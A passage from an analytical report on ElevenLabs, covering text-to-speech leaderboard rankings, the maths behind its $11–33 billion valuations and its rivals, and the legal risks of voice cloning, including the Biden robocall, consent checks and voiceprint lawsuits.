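| Fish Audio S2 Pro (best open weights) | March 2026 | 1,123 | 43% | $15 | $7 |
| TTS-1 HD (OpenAI) | November 2023 | 1,102 | 40% | $30 | $15 |
| Kokoro 82M (open weights) | January 2025 | 1,055 | 34% | $0.65 | $0.32 |

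Eleven v3 ranked tenth. Google charged less than a fifth as much for speech that listeners liked slightly better, so ElevenLabs' customers were presumably paying for other things too, such as its range of voices or the software around them. Kokoro, at the bottom of the market, cost less than a hundredth as much as Eleven v3 but would still win about a third of comparisons with it.

OpenAI's best entry was almost three years old. Its newer GPT-Realtime-2 scored only 1,062, but OpenAI built that model for conversation, and Artificial Analysis tested it on reading text aloud.

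The ratings also show that ElevenLabs gave up little quality for speed in its older models, with Multilingual v2 at 1,097, Turbo v2.5 at 1,098 and Flash v2.5 at 1,081. By the formula, listeners would choose Turbo over Flash only about 52 percent of the time. ElevenLabs' *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?* recommends Turbo to customers who will accept more delay for better quality, while the newer documentation calls the two equivalent and recommends Flash for everything. The newer advice seems reasonable given the small gap. The gap between Flash and Eleven v3 is larger, and listeners would choose v3 about 63 percent of the time.

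The top-ranked model changes often. In the spring 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max was first with a rating of 1,208, and Eleven v3 was third with 1,176. By 3 June, Fun-Realtime-TTS, priced at about $28 per million characters, had taken the lead (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Simba 3.2 had overtaken it by the summer edition. Eleven v3's rating barely changed over these months, but it fell seven places because higher-rated models joined the leaderboard.

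On September 24, *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported Google's latest release. Four days later, ElevenLabs launched v4 and announced that Artificial Analysis ranked it first. At $80 per million characters, v4 costs less than v3 did in the summer but several times as much as most of the rivals in the table. Google's price for its newer Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS is harder to compare because the company charges by the token. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists an introductory rate of 50 cents per million tokens of input text until the end of 2026, and audio output from such models usually costs extra.

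Staniszewski and Dabkowski also write that about 75 percent of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind tests. On the Elo scale, that share corresponds to a 191-point lead, roughly the gap between first and 59th place in the summer table. Such a lead over the best rivals would be extraordinary. More likely, the company's test included weaker competitors or used texts that suit an emotional voice. The first place in an outside ranking is better evidence of the model's quality.

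### What the rankings miss

In the main ranking, each model speaks with its company's own voices, and the company can ask Artificial Analysis to use particular ones, so a pleasant voice can raise a mediocre model's score. In a separate Artificial Analysis ranking, all the models clone the same recordings. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led that ranking at one point with a score of 1,177, according to *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, a Chinese financial news item from 华尔街见闻. That score is not comparable with those in the table because Artificial Analysis calculates each ranking separately.

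Even when the voices are identical, listeners choose the clip they prefer, which may not be the one that sounds most like the original speaker. Likeness may matter more to someone who wants to clone their own voice. In September 2026, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) introduced a ranking that covers voice cloning and more languages, though it concentrates on open models. Artificial Analysis covers English and nine other languages. Buyers have no such independent rating for most of the 90 or more languages that v4 supports.

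Comparing two short clips is also a poor test of a whole audiobook. A narrator's voice can drift between chapters, and a delivery that wins votes in a clip may become tiring over ten hours. One wrong digit in a booking number may hardly affect which clip a listener prefers, but it makes the sentence useless to a caller. Artificial Analysis therefore scores pronunciation in a separate test, where reviewers mark specific words and numbers as right or wrong. It also measures delay separately, including any silence at the start of a clip, which a supplier's own figure may leave out.

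The largest gap is between reading aloud and holding a conversation. On 24 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published ratings from live conversations between paid participants and voice agents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led with 1,046, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 had 1,000 and ElevenLabs' agent had 937. By the same formula, people would prefer Google's agent to ElevenLabs' about 65 percent of the time. The ElevenLabs agent used Eleven v3 for its voice, but its default language model was GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Artificial Analysis found that people tended to favour agents that replied quickly and sounded natural, so a slow chain could lose votes even with a good voice. The test preceded the release of v4 and Eleven Realtime, and a customer could have chosen a stronger language model.

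The length of a conversation also affects why people vote against a voice model. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, collects votes from people who talk to voice models on its chat platform. In the early turns, models lost mostly because they had misunderstood the audio. From about the eleventh turn, the more common reason was the content of their answers, which a better voice does not improve.

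## What the $11 billion price implied and how it has changed

When ElevenLabs announced the Series D, it gave its annual recurring revenue (ARR) at the end of 2025 as more than $330 million. That figure makes the revenue multiple:

$11 billion ÷ $330 million = 33

In May ElevenLabs put ARR for the same date at $350 million, which lowers the multiple to 31. The company did not explain the change, but the new figure is consistent with its earlier "more than $330 million". On either figure, ElevenLabs would need more than 30 years to collect $11 billion from customers at the pace of December 2025, before paying any costs, so the price made sense only if revenue was going to grow a great deal.

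### How fast revenue grew

ElevenLabs had grown very quickly up to then. According to Staniszewski, it took 20 months to reach $100 million of ARR, 10 more to reach $200 million and 5 more to pass $300 million (Gülen, 2026, *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue*). The count starts in early 2023, when the company launched its first model, so the 35 months end around December 2025, as expected.

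Growth sped up in late 2025, but by less than the shrinking intervals of 20, 10 and 5 months suggest, because each additional $100 million is a smaller percentage increase for a larger company. Going from $100 million to $200 million in ten months requires growth of about 7 percent a month. Going from $200 million to between $330 million and $350 million in five months requires about 11 percent a month.

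Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that ElevenLabs added another $100 million in ARR in the first quarter of 2026 and ended March at about $450 million. ARR passed $500 million in April. On stage in July, the podcast host Jason Calacanis put the figure near $600 million, and Staniszewski did not dispute it, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*. ElevenLabs reported $600 million in September, so either Calacanis had rounded up or growth slowed sharply for two months.

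One person told Bloomberg that ARR had reached $700 million by late November (Stanciuc, 2026, *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*). ElevenLabs declined to comment on the figure. If the figure is right, ARR doubled in the first eleven months of 2026, growing about 6.5 percent a month. That is still very fast, but slower than in the months just before the Series D.

### The growth that would justify the price

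A share in a company that pays no dividends is worth what someone will eventually pay for it. Suppose an investor in the Series D wants a return of 20 percent a year for five years, which is a reasonable demand for a risky stake that is hard to sell. Suppose also that in five years the market will value ElevenLabs at 25 times its annual profit, and that the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. The revenue it needs by then is:

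price × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ (profit margin × multiple of profit)

= $11 billion × 1.2^5 ÷ (0.20 × 25) = $27.4 billion ÷ 5 = $5.5 billion

ElevenLabs would have to grow 73 percent a year for five years to get there from $350 million. The table repeats the calculation for other profit margins and for the two later prices, using the ARR at the date of each price.

| Price | Starting ARR | Revenue needed in five years at a 10% margin | At a 20% margin | At a 30% margin |
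|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (February 2026) | $350 million | $10.9 billion (99% growth a year) | $5.5 billion (73%) | $3.6 billion (60%) |
| $22 billion (September 2026) | $600 million | $21.9 billion (105%) | $10.9 billion (79%) | $7.3 billion (65%) |
| $33 billion (November 2026, reported talks) | $700 million | $32.8 billion (116%) | $16.4 billion (88%) | $10.9 billion (73%) |

The revenue needed depends heavily on the assumptions. For an investor content with a 10 percent annual return, ElevenLabs would need only $3.5 billion of revenue at the 20 percent margin, which means growing 59 percent a year. The calculation also leaves out later funding rounds. If ElevenLabs sold another tenth of itself to new investors, the early investor's share would shrink and the revenue needed would rise by about a ninth.

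ElevenLabs has so far grown faster than the February price required. If it ends 2026 with ARR of $750 million, it would need to grow 64 percent a year for four years to reach $5.5 billion by the end of 2030. That will be hard because growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. The profit margin matters nearly as much as growth, and outsiders know very little about it.

### Why the whole company was worth less than $11 billion

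The calculation above takes the $11 billion at face value, but that figure prices common shares as if they carried the new investors' protection.

The round's first $500 million bought about 4.5 percent of ElevenLabs. If another firm later bought the company for $5 billion, a plain 4.5 percent stake would bring in about $227 million, but investors with the usual right to be repaid first would collect the full $500 million. ElevenLabs has not published the investors' contracts, so this right is an assumption, although Forge's summary of the share classes describes exactly this arrangement.

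The right is worth $273 million to the Series D investors in that sale, but it costs the other shareholders fairly little per share. At $54.18 a share, the $11 billion valuation implies about 203 million shares. If the $5 billion were split evenly, each share would get $24.63. If the Series D investors take their $500 million first, each remaining share gets about $23.22. An employee who had counted on $54 a share would lose far more from the low sale price than from the investors' right.

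In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev worked out how much such rights inflate headline valuations. They started with 156 venture-backed American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found enough information on 135. Lawyers and law students read the companies' certificates of incorporation and recorded what each class of shareholder would receive in a sale, a closure or a stock market listing.

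Their method borrows from the pricing of financial options. It assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, and then searches for the value of the whole company that makes those shares worth that price:

amount invested = average, over all possible outcomes, of the investors' payout, discounted to today

In the simplest case, with one class of preferred shares, investors in a sale receive either their percentage of the sale price or as much of their original investment as the price covers, whichever is larger. The model covers many possible sale prices and dates. It assumes that a company's value is very volatile, as past studies of venture investments have found, and that investors wait four years on average for a sale, a listing or a failure.

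In a typical example from Gornall and Strebulaev, a company sells $100 million of preferred shares with an ordinary right to repayment, at a $1 billion valuation. Their model puts the company's fair value at $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30 percent too high. Part of the gap arises because the post-money formula counts stock options that the company has set aside but not yet granted. Without those options, the headline valuation would still be 23 percent too high.

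Gornall and Strebulaev found that the headline valuations of the 135 companies averaged 48 percent above fair value. The price of the newest shares averaged 56 percent above the fair value of common shares. Nearly half of the companies, 65, were worth less than $1 billion at fair value, and 14 had headline valuations more than double their fair value.

The payments company Square is one of the extreme cases. In 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, which implied a valuation of $6 billion. The buyers would be repaid first if the company was sold, and Square promised them at least $18.56 a share if it went public. By the model's estimate, the company was worth only $2.2 billion. Square went public the next year at $9 a share, or about $2.7 billion before counting the money raised in the offering, and had to give those investors $93 million of extra shares.

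ElevenLabs' terms look much milder than Square's, so its headline valuation is probably less inflated. In the model, the overstatement grows as the new investors' stake shrinks. With ordinary terms, it is 30 percent when they buy a tenth of the company and 44 percent when they buy a hundredth. ElevenLabs' new investors bought 4.5 percent, which is between the two. But large companies are more likely to go public in the model, which reduces the overstatement because going public usually cancels the right to repayment. Uber, a very large company whose newest investors had few extra rights, was overvalued by only 12 percent. Applying the range of 12 to 44 percent to ElevenLabs gives a fair value between about $7.6 billion and $9.8 billion in February.

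This estimate is rough, partly because it is not public whether ElevenLabs' newest investors can refuse to convert their shares if a listing values the company below some threshold. Many companies give their newest investors this right. In the model's simple example, a right that covers every listing below the price the investors paid raises the overstatement from 30 to 55 percent.

The results also depend on the model's assumptions. The median overstatement of 37 percent falls to 23 percent if companies always choose between a sale and a listing to suit their common shareholders. It rises to 48 percent if every exit above $1 billion is a listing and every smaller one is a sale. The main version of the model assumes that later rounds do not weaken earlier investors' rights. When Gornall and Strebulaev instead assumed that preferred shareholders lose those rights a quarter of the time, the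 median fell to 28 percent. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) builds later rounds into the model and applies it to 19,000 companies. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56 percent more than common shares on average, and later rounds made little difference to most shares.

The method cannot show whether investors paid too much, because it is based on the assumption that they did not. If Sequoia and the others overestimated ElevenLabs' prospects in February, the company's fair value was even lower.

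### From $11 billion to $22 billion, and perhaps $33 billion

ElevenLabs' revenue grew after the Series D, but investors who joined the third close in May still got the $11 billion valuation. The company had more than $500 million of ARR by then, so they paid less than 22 times ARR. Vinci, the Polish state investor, got the same valuation in June. On 3 July, *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was discussing a share sale at twice that valuation.

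ElevenLabs announced on 30 September that investors had bought $300 million of shares from employees in the tender, or about 1.4 percent of the company at its new $22 billion valuation. Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price, two large American asset managers, led the purchase. Wellington had already bought shares in May, but six other buyers were new to the company, including Goldman Sachs and GIC, a Singaporean state fund. Their purchases are better evidence for the valuation than Wellington's, because they had no existing stake that a higher price would make look more valuable.

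| Date | Event | Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Tender offer | $6.6 billion | somewhat over $200 million | under 33 |
| February 2026 | Series D | $11 billion | $330 million, later given as $350 million | 33 or 31 |
| May 2026 | Third close of the Series D | $11 billion | over $500 million | under 22 |
| September 2026 | Tender offer | $22 billion | about $600 million | 37 |
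| November 2026 | Reported talks | $33 billion | about $700 million | 47 |

The ARR for September 2025 is an estimate based on Staniszewski's account of the company's growth. The May row leaves out the second staff tender because ElevenLabs did not give its price.

Higher revenue explains most of the increase in valuation between February and September. The valuation doubled while ARR rose by about 70 percent, so the ratio of valuation to ARR rose only from 31 to 37. Most of the proposed increase to $33 billion would instead come from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue, since the valuation would rise by half on only a sixth more revenue. They would be paying more even though ElevenLabs was growing more slowly, in percentage terms, than in late 2025.

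The multiple of 47 is a little misleading, however, because it compares a 2027 price with 2026 revenue. Stanciuc reports that ElevenLabs plans to start the round in the first quarter of 2027. If ARR grew at its average 2026 pace of about $32 million a month, it would be near $830 million by the end of March, and the multiple would be 40. At the faster autumn pace of about $50 million a month, the multiple would be 37, the same as in September.

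Stanciuc suggests that the price also rose because the AI company Anthropic had just raised a record $107.3 billion in its stock market listing and made its early backers huge gains. This could well have made investors keener on private AI companies in general, but it is weak evidence of ElevenLabs' own prospects.

The talks were at an early stage in November, and ElevenLabs had announced no new round by early December. Still, earlier leaks have been reliable. The Financial Times reported the $11 billion price in January and Bloomberg the $22 billion price in July, and both deals went through at those valuations. Relaying the latest Bloomberg report, 杨 (2026) writes in *目标估值2200亿！曝英国AI语音创企寻求新融资* that some potential investors want the process to start sooner, which suggests they don't think the price is far too high.

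A separate report may concern the same round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs*, wrote in mid-September that the company hoped to raise more than $500 million, possibly with help from a €5 billion fund that the European Commission backs. At a $33 billion valuation, ElevenLabs could raise $500 million by selling 1.5 percent of itself, a third of the stake it sold to raise the same sum in February.

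Such increases are rare. PitchBook calculated that, between funding rounds from 2005 to October 2025, the valuations of companies already at Series D or later rose by a median of 17.3 percent a year, and a quarter rose by 49.8 percent a year or more. ElevenLabs' valuation doubled in under eight months. PitchBook's figures leave out companies that never raised another round, so the typical late-stage company probably did worse than that median.

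### Multiples of eleven

ElevenLabs' valuations of $1.1 billion, $3.3 billion, $6.6 billion, $11 billion, $22 billion and now $33 billion are all multiples of eleven, a play on the company's name. The company mentions the pattern in its job advertisements. The Polish state's stake also cost $11 million, and the $781 million the company had raised by February is 71 times 11.

A negotiated price is never exact, so a little rounding does no harm. Rounding to the nearest multiple of $1.1 billion moves a valuation by at most $550 million, or 5 percent of $11 billion. But the last three valuations are multiples of $11 billion, and rounding to those could move the price by a quarter or more. It seems unlikely that professional investors would accept a valuation billions of dollars higher just to reach a multiple of 11. Still, the pattern is a reminder that these figures also serve as publicity,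 and nobody should read much into the difference between $22 billion and $20 billion.

### Do the company's figures fit together?

In January 2026 Gülen reported, citing an ElevenLabs post on X, that large companies were using ElevenLabs' agents to manage more than 50,000 calls a month. In September ElevenLabs reported more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. That implies about 5 million a week in February, or 22 million a month. If the January and February figures both covered the whole platform, usage would have grown more than 400-fold in about a month.

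The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. The January figure most likely describes what one large customer, or a small group of them, might handle, and it counts only calls. The September figure covers every customer and includes written chats. ElevenLabs has not explained the difference, so the January figure is not a sound basis for calculating growth.

The 15 million weekly conversations, or 780 million a year, are at least compatible with the company's revenue. At 8 cents a minute, the current list price for phone calls with Eleven Realtime, they would bring in $62 million a year if they averaged one minute and $312 million if they averaged five. Written chats and negotiated discounts would lower both figures.

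ElevenLabs also said that the ARR of ElevenAgents had more than tripled since February. The company's total ARR rose by about $250 million between the end of 2025 and September. If ElevenAgents had exactly tripled and accounted for all of that increase, its ARR would have grown from $125 million to $375 million. Other products presumably grew too, so its actual ARR is probably lower. ElevenAgents may therefore be the company's fastest-growing product and still bring in less than half of the company's revenue.

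In early September ElevenLabs (2026) reported that it had "launched 10 million conversational agents". With 15 million conversations a week, that is an average of 1.5 per agent per week. Most of the agents are probably abandoned experiments.

According to the same announcement, large organisations made up 55 percent of revenue, up from 40 percent a year earlier. If ARR was around $250 million in September 2025, ARR from large organisations grew from about $100 million to $330 million, while ARR from everyone else grew from about $150 million to $270 million. Large customers tend to sign longer contracts, which makes the revenue more dependable.

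Some of the remaining revenue is less predictable. Stripe, which processes ElevenLabs' payments, announced that ElevenLabs had adopted usage-based billing for new pay-as-you-go plans. Customers on these plans can stop using the service at any time without having to cancel.

### Costs and margins

ElevenLabs publicises its revenue growth but not its profits, and no audited accounts for the whole group appear to be public. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, is also unknown. For a voice company, those costs include the computers that run its models and payments to other companies for the use of their models.

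The Next Web reports that ElevenLabs pays "tens of millions of dollars a year" to other AI companies. Taken literally, that could be $20 million to $99 million, or 3 to 16 percent of $600 million. ElevenLabs passes at least part of this cost on to customers by charging separately for the language model in products such as Eleven Realtime. If it counts those charges as revenue, part of its ARR earns little profit.

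ElevenLabs also uses more than 1,000 contractors to label its audio data, and it has paid more than $22 million in total to people who license their voices through its marketplace. Its staff grew from 530 in May to about 800 in September, while ARR grew by only about a fifth, so ARR per employee fell from roughly $940,000 to $750,000. This is normal when a company hires ahead of expected sales, but it means costs were probably growing faster than revenue during the summer.

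Employees received a total of $500 million from the three tender offers between September 2025 and September 2026, as much as the company raised in the first close of its Series D. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* that Staniszewski sees the latest sale as a way to hire and keep researchers whom larger AI companies also want. The buyers paid for the shares in that sale, so it did not use the company's cash.

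### Suppliers that are also competitors

The main objection to ElevenLabs' valuation is that the company depends on its competitors. Many of its customers' voice agents run on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies could raise their model prices or sell complete voice agents for less than ElevenLabs can. OpenAI's GPT-Live voice layer already costs less per minute than Eleven Realtime.

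Calacanis put this problem to Staniszewski in July. Staniszewski replied that customers can switch between language models on ElevenLabs' platform without rebuilding their agents, so they are not tied to one supplier. He also argued that the company's real advantage is in the voice itself. He said better model design matters more for speech than size, which would help a smaller company compete. He also cited the company's labelled audio data, its products for particular industries, and its many voices and integrations with other software. ElevenLabs is also exploring its own language models as a precaution.

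The first part of the reply is convincing about prices. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, so none of them can easily overcharge a company whose customers can switch to another model. It is weaker as a reason for customers to choose ElevenLabs, because GPT-Live also lets developers use another company's language model.

The listening tests only partly support the claim about voice quality. Eleven v4 ranked first in September, but the top-ranked model changes often, so a lead seems real but hard to keep. The data, industry products and connections to other software may be longer-lasting advantages, because leaving would be expensive for a large customer that has built its phone service around them.

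So far the competition has not stopped ElevenLabs' growth. ARR rose from about $600 million to $700 million in the months after OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July. But large companies take time to change suppliers, so the effect of a new rival could appear a year or more later.

Competition could also lower the valuation even if ElevenLabs keeps all its customers. The company cut its list price for speech by a fifth between June and November. If rivals force more cuts and its profit margin ends up at 10 percent instead of 30, it will need three times as much revenue to justify the same valuation.

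### Plans for a stock market listing

ElevenLabs has begun preparing to become a public company. In September it hired Ethan Tandowsky as chief financial officer. He came from Adyen, a Dutch payments company, where he helped with its 2018 stock market listing and became finance chief in 2023.

The timetable is less clear. At the end of September, Staniszewski said he wanted ElevenLabs to be ready for a possible listing within two to two and a half years, according to Dina, or between late 2028 and early 2029. Reports of an interview on 3 November differ. 杨 writes that the company aims to complete its preparations by about 2028, while Sacra writes that Staniszewski called 2028 a good goal for beginning them. Both say he gave no date for the listing itself.

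If ElevenLabs keeps to the later timetable, investors may have to price at least one more round without published accounts. If the company listed, the Series D investors would normally lose their right to be repaid first, so they would lose money on paper if the shares started trading below $54.18, adjusted for any later split.

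## Voice cloning, its misuse and the law

Investors in ElevenLabs also take on its legal risks, many of which come from voice cloning. A user can make an Instant Voice Clone from a short recording, including one of someone else's voice. Clones can harm the people who are fooled by them and the people whose voices they copy. ElevenLabs has so far paid little in penalties over deceptive clones, but lawsuits from people whose voices were copied could become expensive.

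### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to stay at home and save their votes for the general election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded it.

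Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed the events from emails, payment records and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

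The next evening a telemarketing company placed 9,581 calls for Kramer. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to get people to vote for Biden in the primary. Kramer told investigators he had chosen the number deliberately.

Pindrop, a security company that detects fake voices, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had generated it. It also gave Bloomberg News a cleaned-up copy, which ElevenLabs' own detection tool rated an 84 percent match, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The magician later told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, which is stronger evidence than either software result.

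In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so Kramer could have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024). Kramer also faced more than two dozen criminal charges, as Fortune (2024) reported, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and was not penalized in any of these cases.

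In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. It is not publicly known which company's software the impostor used.

### Losses to impersonation

The official fraud figures that campaigners cite cover far more than voice cloning. In a complaint about Speechify, an ElevenLabs rival, the Consumer Federation of America cites $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams reported by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It also cites FBI figures on internet crime in 2025, when more than 201,000 older victims reported losing over $7.7 billion, an average of more than $38,000 each.

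An imposter scam can be an email from a fake bank, with no voice involved, and the FBI's total includes frauds in which nobody imitates a real person. Both agencies also rely on victims to report fraud, and a victim may never learn whether the voice on the phone was synthetic.

Private estimates differ widely. Truecaller, which makes a call-screening app, puts American losses to voice-based fraud at $25 billion a year, according to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*. That is seven times the FTC's figure for all imposter scams. None of these figures measures losses to cloned voices specifically, let alone to clones made with ElevenLabs.

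### Can people hear the difference?

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested ElevenLabs' clones on British listeners. They took recordings of 40 people from a public speech collection and used about four minutes of speech from each to make an Instant Voice Clone. Fifty listeners then heard 80 sentences, one from each person and one from each clone, and judged whether each voice was human or AI-generated.

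The listeners labelled the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real people human 62 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were right about 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of those answers reflect a general habit of saying "human". Psychologists separate that habit from real ability with a measure called d-prime, where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve:

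d-prime = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

= z(62%) − z(58%) ≈ 0.31 − 0.20 ≈ 0.1

A score of zero means that listeners cannot tell human voices from synthetic ones. Another group of 50 listeners scored 1.3 when ElevenLabs' software had invented the synthetic voices instead of copying them from a person. They called the invented voices human 41 percent of the time.

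The second group heard the same 40 real recordings and called them human 81 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when the recordings were mixed with clones. Good clones therefore made people more suspicious of genuine speech. In a final experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, listeners judged 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the real voices to be human.

The listeners in this test did not know the speakers, whereas a parent who gets a scam call knows how their child talks. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away clues. On the other hand, the listeners knew that some voices were fake, while a scammer's target has no such warning and may be frightened. The clones came from an older model, Multilingual v2, and newer models may produce more convincing ones.

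### Detection by software

Since June 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a free AI Speech Classifier, which estimates whether a clip came from the company's models. A clip that it does not flag may still be fake, since another company's software may have produced it.

Companies that detect synthetic speech try to cover voices from many suppliers. ElevenLabs gives one such company, Reality Defender, synthetic speech to help train its detectors. Biometric Update reports that this added more than 295 hours of audio and that ElevenLabs' speech makes up about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data.

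Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from clones, and its detector correctly identifies 99 percent of both real and cloned voices. It would catch 99 clones but also flag 9,999 genuine customers, so only about one flagged call in a hundred would be a clone. The bank could reasonably respond to a flag by asking another security question, but not by accusing the caller of fraud.

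### ElevenLabs' safeguards and an outside test

ElevenLabs says it vets customers when they sign up and blocks clones of celebrities and other "high risk" voices. Its policies prohibit impersonation, including political robocalls, and its *Use Policy* treats even a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation. A 2025 version of its safety page says that human moderators review flagged content and that the company can trace audio back to the account that generated it. The page describes a "growing team" but does not give its size. In January 2024, Staniszewski said that five of the company's 40 employees worked on moderation.

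ElevenLabs' strictest consent check, voiceCAPTCHA, is meant to ensure that customers who make Professional Voice Clones clone only their own voices. Instant Voice Clones had no comparable check when Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Testers easily made clones with those four from publicly available audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Their customers only had to tick a box confirming that they had the speaker's permission, though ElevenLabs also charged $5, which at least creates a payment record. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made unauthorised cloning harder but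 not impossible.

In response, ElevenLabs pointed to its customer screening, voiceCAPTCHA and "No-Go Voices", a tool that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. It also said it was adding signed metadata to its audio so that websites can check where a file came from. Blocking public figures could stop another Biden robocall, but it does not protect a private person whose voice is cloned to ask relatives for money. Metadata does not help someone listening on the phone, because the call carries only the sound.

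Consumer Reports mainly recommended a technical check that the speaker has consented to being cloned. ElevenLabs already has one, so extending it to instant clones looks feasible, although it would add work for honest customers. The company's current safety page still mentions verification only for professional clones.

### The narrators' lawsuit

In August 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs in Delaware, along with two authors and a publisher. The narrators said that two of the company's ready-made voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were clones of their own, according to *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024).

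The plaintiffs in *Vacker v. Eleven Labs* relied partly on rights over their voices and partly on copyright law. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) lists claims that ElevenLabs bypassed the technical protection on recordings and removed information about who owned them.

The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025, the first settlement among 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In November they ended the case with a *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2025), which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. Each side paid its own legal costs. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much ElevenLabs paid. The court never decided whether the company had broken the law, so the question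 remains open for other plaintiffs.

### The Illinois voiceprint case

Seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators from Illinois sued ElevenLabs on 11 May 2026. They include Carol Marin, a broadcaster for five decades, and Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024. They allege in their *Complaint* (Loevy & Loevy, 2026) that ElevenLabs trained its models on their published recordings without asking or paying them. They want to represent everyone in Illinois in the same position.

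The main claim rests on an Illinois law of 2008, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint, a mathematical description of a voice that identifies the speaker. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs claim violations of five provisions and argue that each one entitles every person to separate damages. If a court agreed on every point, the highest total for 1,000 people would be:

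1,000 people × 5 provisions × $5,000 = $25 million

If ElevenLabs had only been negligent, the total would be $5 million. The number of Illinois speakers in its training data is not public, but at the highest rate, 20,000 of them would bring damages to $500 million, the amount ElevenLabs raised in February. Facebook paid about $650 million to settle a case under the same law, though ElevenLabs' training data probably includes far fewer Illinois speakers than Facebook had Illinois users.

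The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy its models or retrain them without the disputed recordings. They name every main family of speech models up to Eleven v3. Such an order could hurt the company more than the damages, because most of its products depend on these models. Courts seldom order this, but the possibility strengthens the plaintiffs' position in settlement talks.

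A central question is whether a speech model contains voiceprints. Such models usually need a new sample to imitate anyone, so ElevenLabs could argue that its models hold no record that identifies Marin. The plaintiffs say the voiceprints are encoded in the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also quote ElevenLabs' acknowledgment in its privacy policy that the law may treat voice data as biometric. But that passage is about the company's users, so it is weak evidence about the recordings used for training.

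The case is one of nine that the group filed that week (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). By early August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss similar suits against them (MediaPost, 2026, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*). No ruling on the claims against ElevenLabs appears to be public.

In another Illinois case, a federal judge in June allowed a lawsuit over Facebook and Messenger audio to continue because it was unclear whether Meta's systems could identify people by their voices (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). If judges apply the same reasoning to ElevenLabs, the company may have to disclose far more about how its models work than it has published.

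Suing a voice company can also be futile if the company has little money. Lovo's bankruptcy filing in May 2026 paused a lawsuit by two actors who accused it of training on their voices. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. ElevenLabs has hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, which makes it a more attractive defendant.

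### Paying for voices

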